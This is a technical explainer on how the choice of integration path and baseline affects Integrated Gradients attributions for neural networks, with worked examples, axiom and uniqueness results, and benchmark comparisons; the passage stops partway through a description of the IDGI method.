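# The choice of integration path in Integrated Gradients, and whether geodesics on a learned data manifold explain more faithfully

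## Integrated Gradients and attribution along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), a method that explains one output of a neural network by giving each input feature an attribution, a number for the feature's share in that output. IG computes these attributions by adding up the network's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained. Infinitely many other paths join the same two points, and most of them give different attributions. Researchers have since proposed paths that depend on the network's own gradients, or that stay close to realistic data, and have claimed that these paths give cleaner and more faithful attributions.

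The standard case is an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as dog or cat. The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one xᵢ for each pixel value, and F(x) is the score for a single category. Someone who sees a high score for "dog" may want to know which pixels produced it. A saliency map is a picture of the same size as the photograph in which the brightness or colour of each pixel shows its attribution. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions fell on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. They were positive around the rim and negative inside, which suggests that the grade depended on the lesion's boundary.

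Such a map is computed from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each derivative measures how fast F changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly. For a linear model F = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the derivative is the weight wᵢ, and wᵢxᵢ is exactly the feature's part of the sum. In a deep network the derivative varies from place to place, and its value at the input can misrepresent the feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At the input x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient assigns nothing to the only feature. This is called saturation, where the output hardly changes near the input although it changed a great deal earlier. Averaging the derivative from 0 to 2 gives 1/2, and multiplying by the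 distance of 2 recovers the full change of 1. IG does the same averaging and multiplication for many features at once.

### The formula and how to compute it

Two ingredients are needed besides the network. One is a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images people often take a black picture, a convention with troubles of its own. The other is a path γ(t), which starts at the baseline when t = 0 and arrives at the input when t = 1. The path attribution of feature i is

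Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

The first factor is the slope of F in the direction of feature i at the current point on the path, and the second is the rate at which feature i changes there. Feature i receives no attribution at that point if it isn't changing or if F is flat in its direction.

IG is the case of the straight line, γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Every feature then moves at a constant speed, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

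IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In words, the attribution is the distance the feature travels times the average slope it meets. A computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

With a black baseline, this means making m copies of the photograph, from nearly black up to full brightness, computing the gradient at each, averaging the gradients, and multiplying the average by the photograph's pixel values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* that the error of such sums shrinks in proportion to 1/m for a smooth model.

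### Completeness

The attributions along any path add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. As t advances, F changes at the rate

d/dt F(γ(t)) = Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the Aᵢ on the right. This derivation does not require the path to be a straight line.

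Completeness puts attributions in the units of the model's output, so they can be read as shares of a prediction. For a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, because if the attributions don't sum to the required total, the number of steps m is too small. It can't show whether one path is better than another, since the exact attributions along every path sum to the same total.

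Networks built from ReLUs have kinks where the gradient is undefined, so the derivation needs conditions on F. The 2017 paper asked only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets them and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. They proved completeness when F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. The second condition can fail even for simple functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline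 (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line between these points runs along the crease where x₁ = x₂, and neither partial derivative exists there, so IG is undefined.

### One function on three paths

How much the route matters shows up already with two features. Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, an example that Lerma and Lucas use, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, so there is 1 to share out. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. The attributions are therefore

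A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁ and A₂ = ∫ x₁ dx₂

Drawn in the unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, A₁ is the area under the path and A₂ the area above it.

On the straight line, both features equal t, so each attribution is ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. On the curve x₂ = x₁², the first attribution is A₁ = ∫₀¹ x₁² dx₁ = 1/3. Since dx₂ = 2x₁ dx₁, the second is A₂ = ∫₀¹ 2x₁² dx₁ = 2/3. The last path raises x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0, then raises x₂ to 1. During the first leg the slope for x₁ is x₂ = 0, so A₁ = 0. During the second leg the slope for x₂ is x₁ = 1, so A₂ = 1.

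| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same function, baseline and input. For a product, the feature that changes later along the path receives more attribution, because the other feature is already large by then.

For the same function, a Riemann sum with m steps along the straight line gives each feature an attribution of (m + 1)/(2m), so the total is 1.05 with 20 steps and about 1.003 with 300.

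The exact attributions don't depend on the speed along the path. If we replace γ(t) with γ(s(t)), where s rises from 0 to 1, each feature's speed is multiplied by s′(t). Since s′(t) dt = ds, the integral equals the original one. For example, we can rewrite the curve x₁ = t, x₂ = t² as x₁ = t², x₂ = t⁴. Then A₁ = ∫₀¹ t⁴ · 2t dt = 1/3, as before. All features must share the same s, because slowing one relative to the others changes the path and therefore the attributions. A Riemann sum with few steps can also shift slightly under a new s, because its sample points fall elsewhere.

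Changing the speed along the path is different from weighting some gradients more than others. Kamalov and colleagues study weighting, which multiplies the gradient by a weight but leaves the movement unchanged, and show that completeness then does not hold in general. With weight t on the straight line, the attributions in the product example are 1/3 and 1/3, which leaves a third of the output unattributed.

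### The axioms and the case for a straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by axioms, properties that an attribution method ought to have, because they saw no experiment that could do the job. If one deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and the score collapses, the attributions may be good, or the network may simply never have met such a mutilated picture. Besides completeness they use five axioms:

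- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature on which F does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
- Linearity: the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
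- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the flat ReLU example showed. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, fail implementation invariance. They replace derivatives with differences over a finite step, and the chain rule does not hold for such differences, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

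Path attribution along any fixed path satisfies dummy, implementation invariance and linearity. It also satisfies sensitivity if the path is monotone, meaning that each feature only increases or only decreases from baseline to input. A feature with the same value at both ends then stays constant, so if only one feature differs, it receives the whole change in the model's output. These properties hold for every monotone path, so they are not grounds for preferring one over another. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line as the simplest path to define and argued that it is the only one that preserves symmetry.

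The product example contains the core of their proof. x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in the product, but they receive 1/3 and 2/3 on the curve. Another curve might split this product evenly if x₁ is ahead on one stretch and x₂ on another. But if one feature is ahead anywhere on a curve, one can construct a symmetric function that behaves like a product on the stretch where that feature stays ahead and is constant before and after. The feature that is ahead then receives less attribution than the other.

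"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) also considers an alternative to single-path methods, Shapley–Shubik, which switches the features from baseline value to input value one at a time and averages the result over all n! possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole change to x₁, which limits the minimum, while Shapley–Shubik attributes 1/2 to each feature. The paper concedes that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective", but objects that Shapley–Shubik takes too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and no computer can run through 10,000! orders.

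### Cost sharing, and what the uniqueness theorems now say

The mathematics comes from economics, where it was used to divide a joint bill. F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x₁, …, xₙ of n participants, and each attribution is one participant's share. IG with a baseline of zero is the Aumann–Shapley rule, which is based on the theory in Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts how Billera, Heath and Raanan turned that theory into a pricing rule for shared costs. They applied it to internal telephone billing rates in 1978.

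Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive cost-sharing rules are sums of path methods. The Aumann–Shapley and Shapley–Shubik rules come from different paths. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks and concluded that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance.

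That conclusion is false as stated. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) re-examines its assumptions. The cost-sharing theorem assumes that a larger demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input increases, so negative attributions must be allowed, and this also admits paths that double back.

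For the product x₁x₂, such a path can give a negative attribution to an input that can only raise the output. Suppose the path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then reaches (1, 1) by increasing x₁ first and x₂ second. The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They still sum to 1, and the four axioms still hold. Each further lap moves another unit of attribution from x₁ to x₂.

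Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if F never decreases as the features move from baseline to input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the monotone path methods and their weighted averages. This family includes IG, Shapley–Shubik and the method for every curved path on which no feature reverses direction. They also extended the result to networks with ReLU and max layers, with conditions on where the kinks lie.

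The second half of the 2017 argument, from that family to the straight line, also had a gap. Symmetry applies only to features that share the same starting and final values. Lerma and Lucas proved that such features must stay equal to each other along a strictly monotone smooth path, then built paths that are straight in those cases but in general curved in the others. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's counterexample, feature i is at x′ᵢ + dᵢ · t^(dᵢ²) at time t, where dᵢ is the distance it has to travel. If two features both travel 1/2, they follow the straight line at a varying speed, so they get their IG values. If one travels 1 and the other 1/2, the path bends. For the product of the two features between (0, 0) and (1, 1/2), IG gives 1/4 to each feature, while the bent path gives 2/5 and 1/10 without violating symmetry.

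Lerma and Lucas called their own construction artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines for it. However, paths with a practical purpose can also preserve symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves this for the path its method uses, which moves the features with the smallest gradients first. Interchangeable features that start with equal values have equal gradients, so they move at the same rate and their values stay equal.

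Singling out one path requires more assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions not depend on the units of a feature. For example, a model that takes temperature in Fahrenheit must give the same attributions when rewritten for Celsius. If the path depends only on its two endpoints, it must then have the same shape for all inputs, up to rescaling each feature. Symmetry makes that shape a straight line between the all-zeros and all-ones inputs, and rescaling keeps it straight for all other endpoints. IG is therefore the only monotone path method that meets these conditions.

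The argument about units is natural for temperatures but less so for pixels, which already share one scale. A path that follows the data has a different shape for each photograph, so anyone who wants such a path will reject this axiom.

The same paper derives IG from three other sets of assumptions. One requires proportionality. With a zero baseline, if F depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's share must be proportional to its amount. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for investors splitting a return than for a network. Another requires that if F responds at least as steeply to one feature as G does to another, the first feature must receive at least as much attribution per unit of movement. The third starts with products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total and x₂ 1/101, in proportion to the exponents, whereas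 Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Anyone who finds IG's split fairer, and who also accepts a continuity condition that extends it from such products to other smooth functions, is committed to IG.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety organisation, gives another argument for the straight-line path, based on work on the inner layers of networks. It adds the requirement that attributions behave sensibly when the coordinate axes are rotated. If a rotation puts the whole activation along one axis, that axis should get the whole attribution. This requirement is reasonable for inner layers because, unlike pixels, they have no natural axes. The proof sketch also relies on the uncorrected form of Friedman's theorem. One commenter on the post denied that attributions need to satisfy completeness, and the reply was that without some such normalisation the numbers hardly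 count as attributions.

So the straight line is the unique choice only under axioms that a user may not want. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the path among five modelling choices that such methods depend on, and ask researchers to report it along with the heatmap.

The case for another path therefore has to rest on something other than these axioms, usually the ideas of faithfulness and the data manifold. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, rather than how plausible it looks to a person. The data manifold is the low-dimensional curved surface in input space that real data are assumed to lie on or near.

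## The baseline and what it counts as absent

By completeness, the attributions along any path sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline x′. They therefore explain why the network gave this output rather than the one it gives at x′. Sundararajan and colleagues motivated this comparison by noting that when people blame something on a cause, they imagine what would have happened without it.

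In the cost-sharing problems behind IG, the meaning of "without a participant" is clear, because a participant can stay out of the project. But a pixel in a photograph always has some value, and every value is a colour, so somebody has to choose which colour, or which mixture of colours, will represent a missing pixel.

The choice of baseline affects the attributions even for the simple product F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). The output is 0 at the baselines (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1, 0), so the attributions sum to 1 in each case. IG gives the two features 1/2 and 1/2 from the first baseline, 1/4 and 3/4 from the second, and 0 and 1 from the third. All three paths are straight, and each pair of attributions is correct for its baseline. From (1, 0), for example, x₁ already has its final value, so the change in output is due entirely to x₂.

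Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, which lets users read the attributions as shares of the output. The three baselines above all meet this condition, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Some bad baselines meet it too. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions computed with that picture as the baseline may contain artefacts of it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also asked that the baseline carry no signal. They considered both a black image and an image of random noise suitable, though a black baseline may show edges more cleanly. For text, they replaced each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. No word has that vector, but they defended the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

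### Features that already match the baseline

IG multiplies the average slope by the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets no attribution, however steep the slope. With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution, and dark pixels get less than bright ones with the same average slope. For example, a pixel of brightness 10 gets 1/25 as much as a pixel of brightness 250.

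*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares several baselines for image classifiers. For a photograph of a killer whale, the IG map leaves out the black parts of the animal. The paper also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of 0, a baseline of zeros gives that feature no attribution, although such a level would be fatal.

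Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a feature at its baseline value, because that value is meant to represent the feature's absence. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore count as absent and receive no credit, even when they depict black skin.

A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets zero attribution on every monotone path, because its value never changes. A path that changes the feature and then returns it to its original value can give it a nonzero attribution. For the product x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1), the curve x₁ = 1 + t(1 − t), x₂ = t gives x₁ an attribution of −1/6 and x₂ an attribution of 7/6, where the straight line gives 0 and 1. Whether such a nonzero attribution corrects the omission or only reflects the detour depends on the reason for taking that path.

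### What each baseline treats as missing

White and mean-colour baselines have the same defect as black, but for pixels of their own colour. Using the valid image farthest from the photograph as the baseline avoids this. This baseline replaces every dark value with the maximum and every bright value with the minimum, so no pixel matches its baseline value. However, it is a harsh negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains much information about the original, so it hardly represents a lack of information.

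When the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, what is absent is fine detail. This is close to how people think of an obscured picture, and it keeps the rough colours. But blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and gets little attribution. The attribution map therefore favours edges and texture over the inside of a smooth surface.

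With a random-noise baseline, a missing pixel is one whose value could be anything. A single noise image still matches some of the photograph's pixels by chance, which leaves random gaps in the attribution map. Averaging the attributions over many noise images reduces these gaps. If the noise is Gaussian and centred on the photograph, this is close to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that such maps may look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel out of a similar group.

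Pixels in real photographs aren't independent, however, and the training data offer a better model of what an unknown pixel might have been. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses the data themselves as baselines:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′))]

The expectation E is over training images x′ and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To approximate EGᵢ, we pick a random training image and a random point on the straight line from it to the input, multiply the gradient at that point by the difference between the two images, and average the results over many samples. A black pixel in the input can receive attribution from every training image except those that are also black there.

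Expected Gradients attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the training images, so they explain why a photograph scores higher than a typical one. The method needs more samples than IG to converge. It also drops the requirement that a baseline carry no signal, since its baselines are training photographs, which contain objects and scenery. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Expected Gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background.

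Absence can also be defined at the output. A maximum-entropy baseline is an input for which the network gives each of C categories probability 1/C. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use this baseline for their path method and credit the principle to Tan and colleagues. The usual baselines often fail this standard. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, fed networks images made up entirely of a baseline and found that, for most of the baselines they tried, the network confidently predicted some category. A black image may score near zero for "dog" and still score high for another category. However, many images could produce an even prediction, including adversarial ones like the altered microscope.

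A counterfactual baseline compares the input with a specific alternative rather than with absence. For a picture of a dog, the alternative might be a similar picture that the network classifies as a cat. *GANMEX* uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images, for these one-against-one explanations. Features that match the baseline get zero attribution, which is an advantage here because whatever the dog and the cat have in common can't explain why the network chose one over the other. Some fields have a natural alternative to compare with. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics where averaging over background events, the ordinary collisions among which physicists look for a signal, gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

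### Can measurement pick a baseline?

Looking at attribution maps won't settle the choice of baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after setting the brightness of the top-left corner to 255 · y/9, where y is the digit. The network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that it relied heavily on that patch. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. A plain edge detector traced the digit, which looks far more sensible but has nothing to do with what the network learned. With a black baseline, IG would give the patch no attribution for the digit 0, because the corner is already black.

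They then ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, replacing the most highly attributed pixels and recording how fast the score fell. Uniform noise, training images and blur all did well as baselines. Blur did especially well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones. A baseline may therefore win simply because it represents missing pixels the same way the test does, and the paper does not name a best one.

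*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures this sensitivity with a score called DiffID. The insertion test restores pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and takes the area under the curve of the model's confidence. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and computes the area in the same way. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a high value means that the top-ranked pixels raise confidence quickly when restored and lower it quickly when removed. The subtraction is meant to cancel distortions caused by showing the network altered images.

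Kim and colleagues computed DiffID for the classifier ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet images, using three baselines: zeros (black), the mean of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input. They tested IG, Guided IG, and their own Spectral IG, which introduces an image's dominant structure before its fine detail.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
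| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image almost doubles IG's score, even though the path is still a straight line. The gap between Spectral IG and IG shrinks from 0.189 with black to 0.010 with blur. The order of the methods also changes, with Guided IG first for the mean baseline and last for blur. Kim and colleagues reasonably read the last column as evidence that their path is robust to the baseline. The same figures also show that a comparison using only a black baseline can make a new path look much better than it would with another baseline.

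DiffID also needs a baseline, because removed pixels must be replaced with something. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking of methods changed with the replacement used. The effect appears even in a linear model. Replacing xᵢ with 0 subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the output, and they proved that IG and gradient times input are among the optimal methods in this case. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of xᵢ, and the plain gradient is optimal instead. The replacements that removed information best also produced the least natural images.

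Subtracting one score from the other may not cancel these distortions. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the training data, and 80% of the deletion score while the image is still close to it. The jump from 0.156 to 0.304 is therefore good evidence that the baseline matters, but weaker evidence that blur is the right baseline.

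### Weighting several baselines

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines IG maps from six baselines: black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the image's corners, and two images of random noise. For each map, it counts how many of the top pixels must be masked to halve the model's score. The final map is an average of the six, each weighted in proportion to one over its count.

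Across seven networks, this lowered the deletion score by 19% to 36% compared with an equal average of the six maps, and raised the overlap with hand-drawn object outlines by 6% to 19%. Tran and colleagues call the equal average Expected Gradients, but its baselines are artificial images rather than training photographs. The deletion result is partly circular, because baselines that do better on a deletion test get larger weights. The overlap result avoids this circularity, but it measures only agreement with where people see the object. The method takes 3.45 seconds per image against 0.60, about 5.7 times as long. Because the weights vary from image to image, the reference output from which the attributions are measured varies too.

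Kamalov and colleagues place the baselines on the straight line and average the IG maps computed from each one. With evenly spread baselines, this equals IG with weight t on the gradients, the scheme that left a third of the product's output unattributed. That third is the average output at the new baselines. They model the gradient as a signal plus random noise, prove that the variance of the attribution falls to a third, and confirm this on three small functions. But the signal also shrinks. For a linear function it halves, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal.

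### Baseline error and route error

None of these schemes fits easily with a path that is supposed to stay on the data manifold. A black image isn't a natural image, so a path from it begins off the manifold. Manifold IG, which draws its path on a surface learned by a generative model, therefore needs that model to produce a black or white endpoint.

If the baseline is a real photograph, the path starts at a realistic image, but the images along it can still be unrealistic. Halfway along the straight line from a photograph of a beach to one of a dog, the image is an overlay of the two, and the network's training data probably contained nothing like it. Expected Gradients evaluates gradients on such overlays.

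Errors from the baseline and errors from the path need different remedies. If the baseline doesn't match what the user means by absence, changing the path may not help. For example, no monotone path from a black image can give the whale's black skin any attribution. But if the error comes from gradients that reflect the model's odd behaviour on unnatural images along the path, another path between the same endpoints might avoid it. Two paths with the same endpoints divide the same total, so comparing them isolates the effect of the path. Changing the baseline changes what the input is compared with, and usually the total as well.

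Published comparisons often change the baseline and the path at once. In Kim and colleagues' main ImageNet test with ResNet-18, IG scored 0.159 from a black baseline, while Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the photograph, scored 0.312. In the sensitivity test, IG scored 0.304 on a straight line from a blurred copy. Going by these scores, nearly all of Blur IG's advantage comes from its baseline, though the two tests may differ in their images and in the strength of the blur.

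## Where the noise on a straight path comes from

Even with a well-chosen baseline, an IG map of a photograph usually contains speckle, meaning isolated pixels with strong attributions scattered over both the object and the background. Researchers call this noise, but the word can mean numerical error, erratic gradients, or attributions that merely look wrong to a person.

Numerical error is the gap between the Riemann sum and the exact integral, and it shrinks as the number of steps grows. Checking that the attributions sum to the right total catches only part of this error, because errors of opposite sign in different pixels can cancel.

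Erratic gradients add noise even when the integral is computed exactly. A deep network's derivative with respect to one pixel can switch between positive and negative as the image changes slightly, and the integral adds up these derivatives along the path. They are real properties of the network, but they may have little to do with why the photograph got its score.

An attribution can also look like noise even when it is right about the network. For example, a correct map for the digit classifier that relied on the brightness of a corner patch highlights a corner where there is no digit. Removing that highlight would make the explanation worse. Only numerical error and erratic gradients are faults of the method, so a cleaner map isn't automatically more faithful.

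Numerical error seems to be the smallest of these problems for IG at the usual step counts. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024), a reproduction study, increased the number of steps from 32 to 128 for the image classifier Inception-v3, and IG's insertion score rose only from 0.129 to 0.135. The extra steps hardly improved the ranking of pixels, so most of the speckle must have another source.

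### Why a plateau produces speckle

Completeness also holds for each stretch of a path, so the attributions collected between t = a and t = b sum to F(γ(b)) − F(γ(a)). If the output is flat on that stretch, they sum to zero, but individual attributions can still be large if the positive and negative ones cancel.

Suppose F changes on a plateau only through the term 3(x₁ − x₂), and the straight path brightens both pixels at the same rate. The difference x₁ − x₂ then stays constant, and so does the output. If each pixel brightens by 0.8 there, x₁ gets an attribution of 2.4 and x₂ gets −2.4. With many thousands of pixels, the same cancellation appears as scattered positive and negative dots, which all look bright on a map of absolute values.

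For the plateau to produce speckle, its derivatives must be individually large and cancel only in the sum Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Sarpong and Commey instead describe saturation as derivatives that stay near zero over long stretches and so obscure important features. If every derivative on the plateau were zero, the plateau would add nothing to the map, not even speckle.

How much speckle builds up depends on whether the errors persist from one step to the next. Take 50 steps, with an output that stops rising after step 10, and a pixel that moves by 1 in total. Each step adds 1/50 of the pixel's current gradient. On the 40 plateau steps, let that gradient vary around zero with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent, the plateau adds noise with standard deviation

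√40 · s/50 ≈ 0.13s

If the gradient has the same error at every step, the errors don't cancel and the figure is 40s/50 = 0.8s. If the errors are partly correlated, with correlation ρ between every pair of steps, the figure is (s/50) · √(40 + 1560ρ). A correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.28s, more than twice the figure for independent errors.

The ten steps of the rise have an average gradient of g and contribute 0.2g. If the errors are fully correlated, the plateau noise equals this contribution when s is a quarter of g. The noise from a long plateau can therefore outweigh a short rise, even though the plateau's gradients are much weaker.

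### How much of the map comes from the plateau

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using 200 steps and a baseline of zeros, which is grey for their normalised images. They split each path where the output had made 90% of its total change, and computed separate attributions for the rise before the split and the plateau after it. The two maps add up to ordinary IG.

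The maps were compared by removing pixels in steps of 10%, once from the top of each map's ranking and once from the bottom, and taking the area between the two curves of the model's output. An area of zero means the ranking gives no information about which pixels matter.

| Network | Position of the cut (0 to 1) | Plateau attributions relative to rise (absolute values) | Area: rise only | Area: whole path | Area: plateau only |
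|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

In Inception-v3, the last tenth of the output change takes up almost three quarters of the path and contributes about two and a half times as much absolute attribution as everything before it. If the plateau is instead taken to start at 99% of the output change, the ratio is still 1.60 for Inception-v3 but falls to 0.80 for VGG-19. The ordinary IG map also resembles the plateau map more than the rise map. Its cosine similarity (1 for maps with identical proportions, 0 for unrelated ones) is between 0.85 and 0.88 with the plateau map and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the rise map. Miglani and colleagues explain that the plateau's gradients are weaker than those on the rise but stay well above zero, so they add up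 over the plateau's length.

However, the plateau map alone keeps about 60% of the full map's score in all three networks (last column), so its attributions can't be pure noise. They are still a poorer guide to the model than those from the rise.

The noise also depends on which output IG explains. Miglani and colleagues explained the logit, the raw score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Explaining the probability p instead multiplies the gradient of the category's logit by p(1 − p), leaving aside terms from the other categories. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it shrinks the plateau's gradients much more when the prediction is confident. Two IG maps of the same photograph can therefore differ in speckle just because one explains the logit and the other the probability.

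### Gradients at a right angle to the path

The slope of the output along the line is the length of the gradient times the length of the line times the cosine of the angle between them. If the output is flat while the gradient is long, the gradient must be almost perpendicular to the line. This is expected for images, because they have so many dimensions that any gradient unrelated to the line's direction will be nearly perpendicular to it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space of that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/388.

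*Guided Integrated Gradients* shows such a case. For one photograph and a black baseline, the slope along the line is close to zero from t = 0.3 to the end, but the gradient's magnitude stays large. The paper reports that the two differ by an order of magnitude. It also reports that, for one photograph, the gradients at different points on the line are correlated, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would. Kamalov and colleagues assume uncorrelated noise in their analysis, which is the favourable case in the plateau example.

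The same paper traces these large gradients to the shape of the network's output. In its demonstration, two images very close to a point on the line have very different scores, one very low and one very high. The slope between such images must be steep. For example, if they are 0.1 apart and differ in score by 0.9, the slope must be at least 9 somewhere between them. The abstract of *Guided Integrated Gradients* on Google's research site attributes the noise to "adversarial examples" along the IG path, whereas the conference version attributes it to accumulated noise. The images in the demonstration lie beside the line rather than on it, so the conference wording fits the evidence better. These demonstrations use single photographs, so they don't establish how common the pattern is.

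Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, start from the same geometry. They split each step of the path into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Moving along the perpendicular part leaves the output unchanged, at least for a small step, so they call it the noise direction and discard it. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), takes the change in output d over one step and gives feature i the amount

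d · gᵢ² / Σₖ gₖ²

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to feature i. These amounts sum to d, so completeness survives. But the distance the feature moves has dropped out of the formula, and squaring has removed the sign of its gradient.

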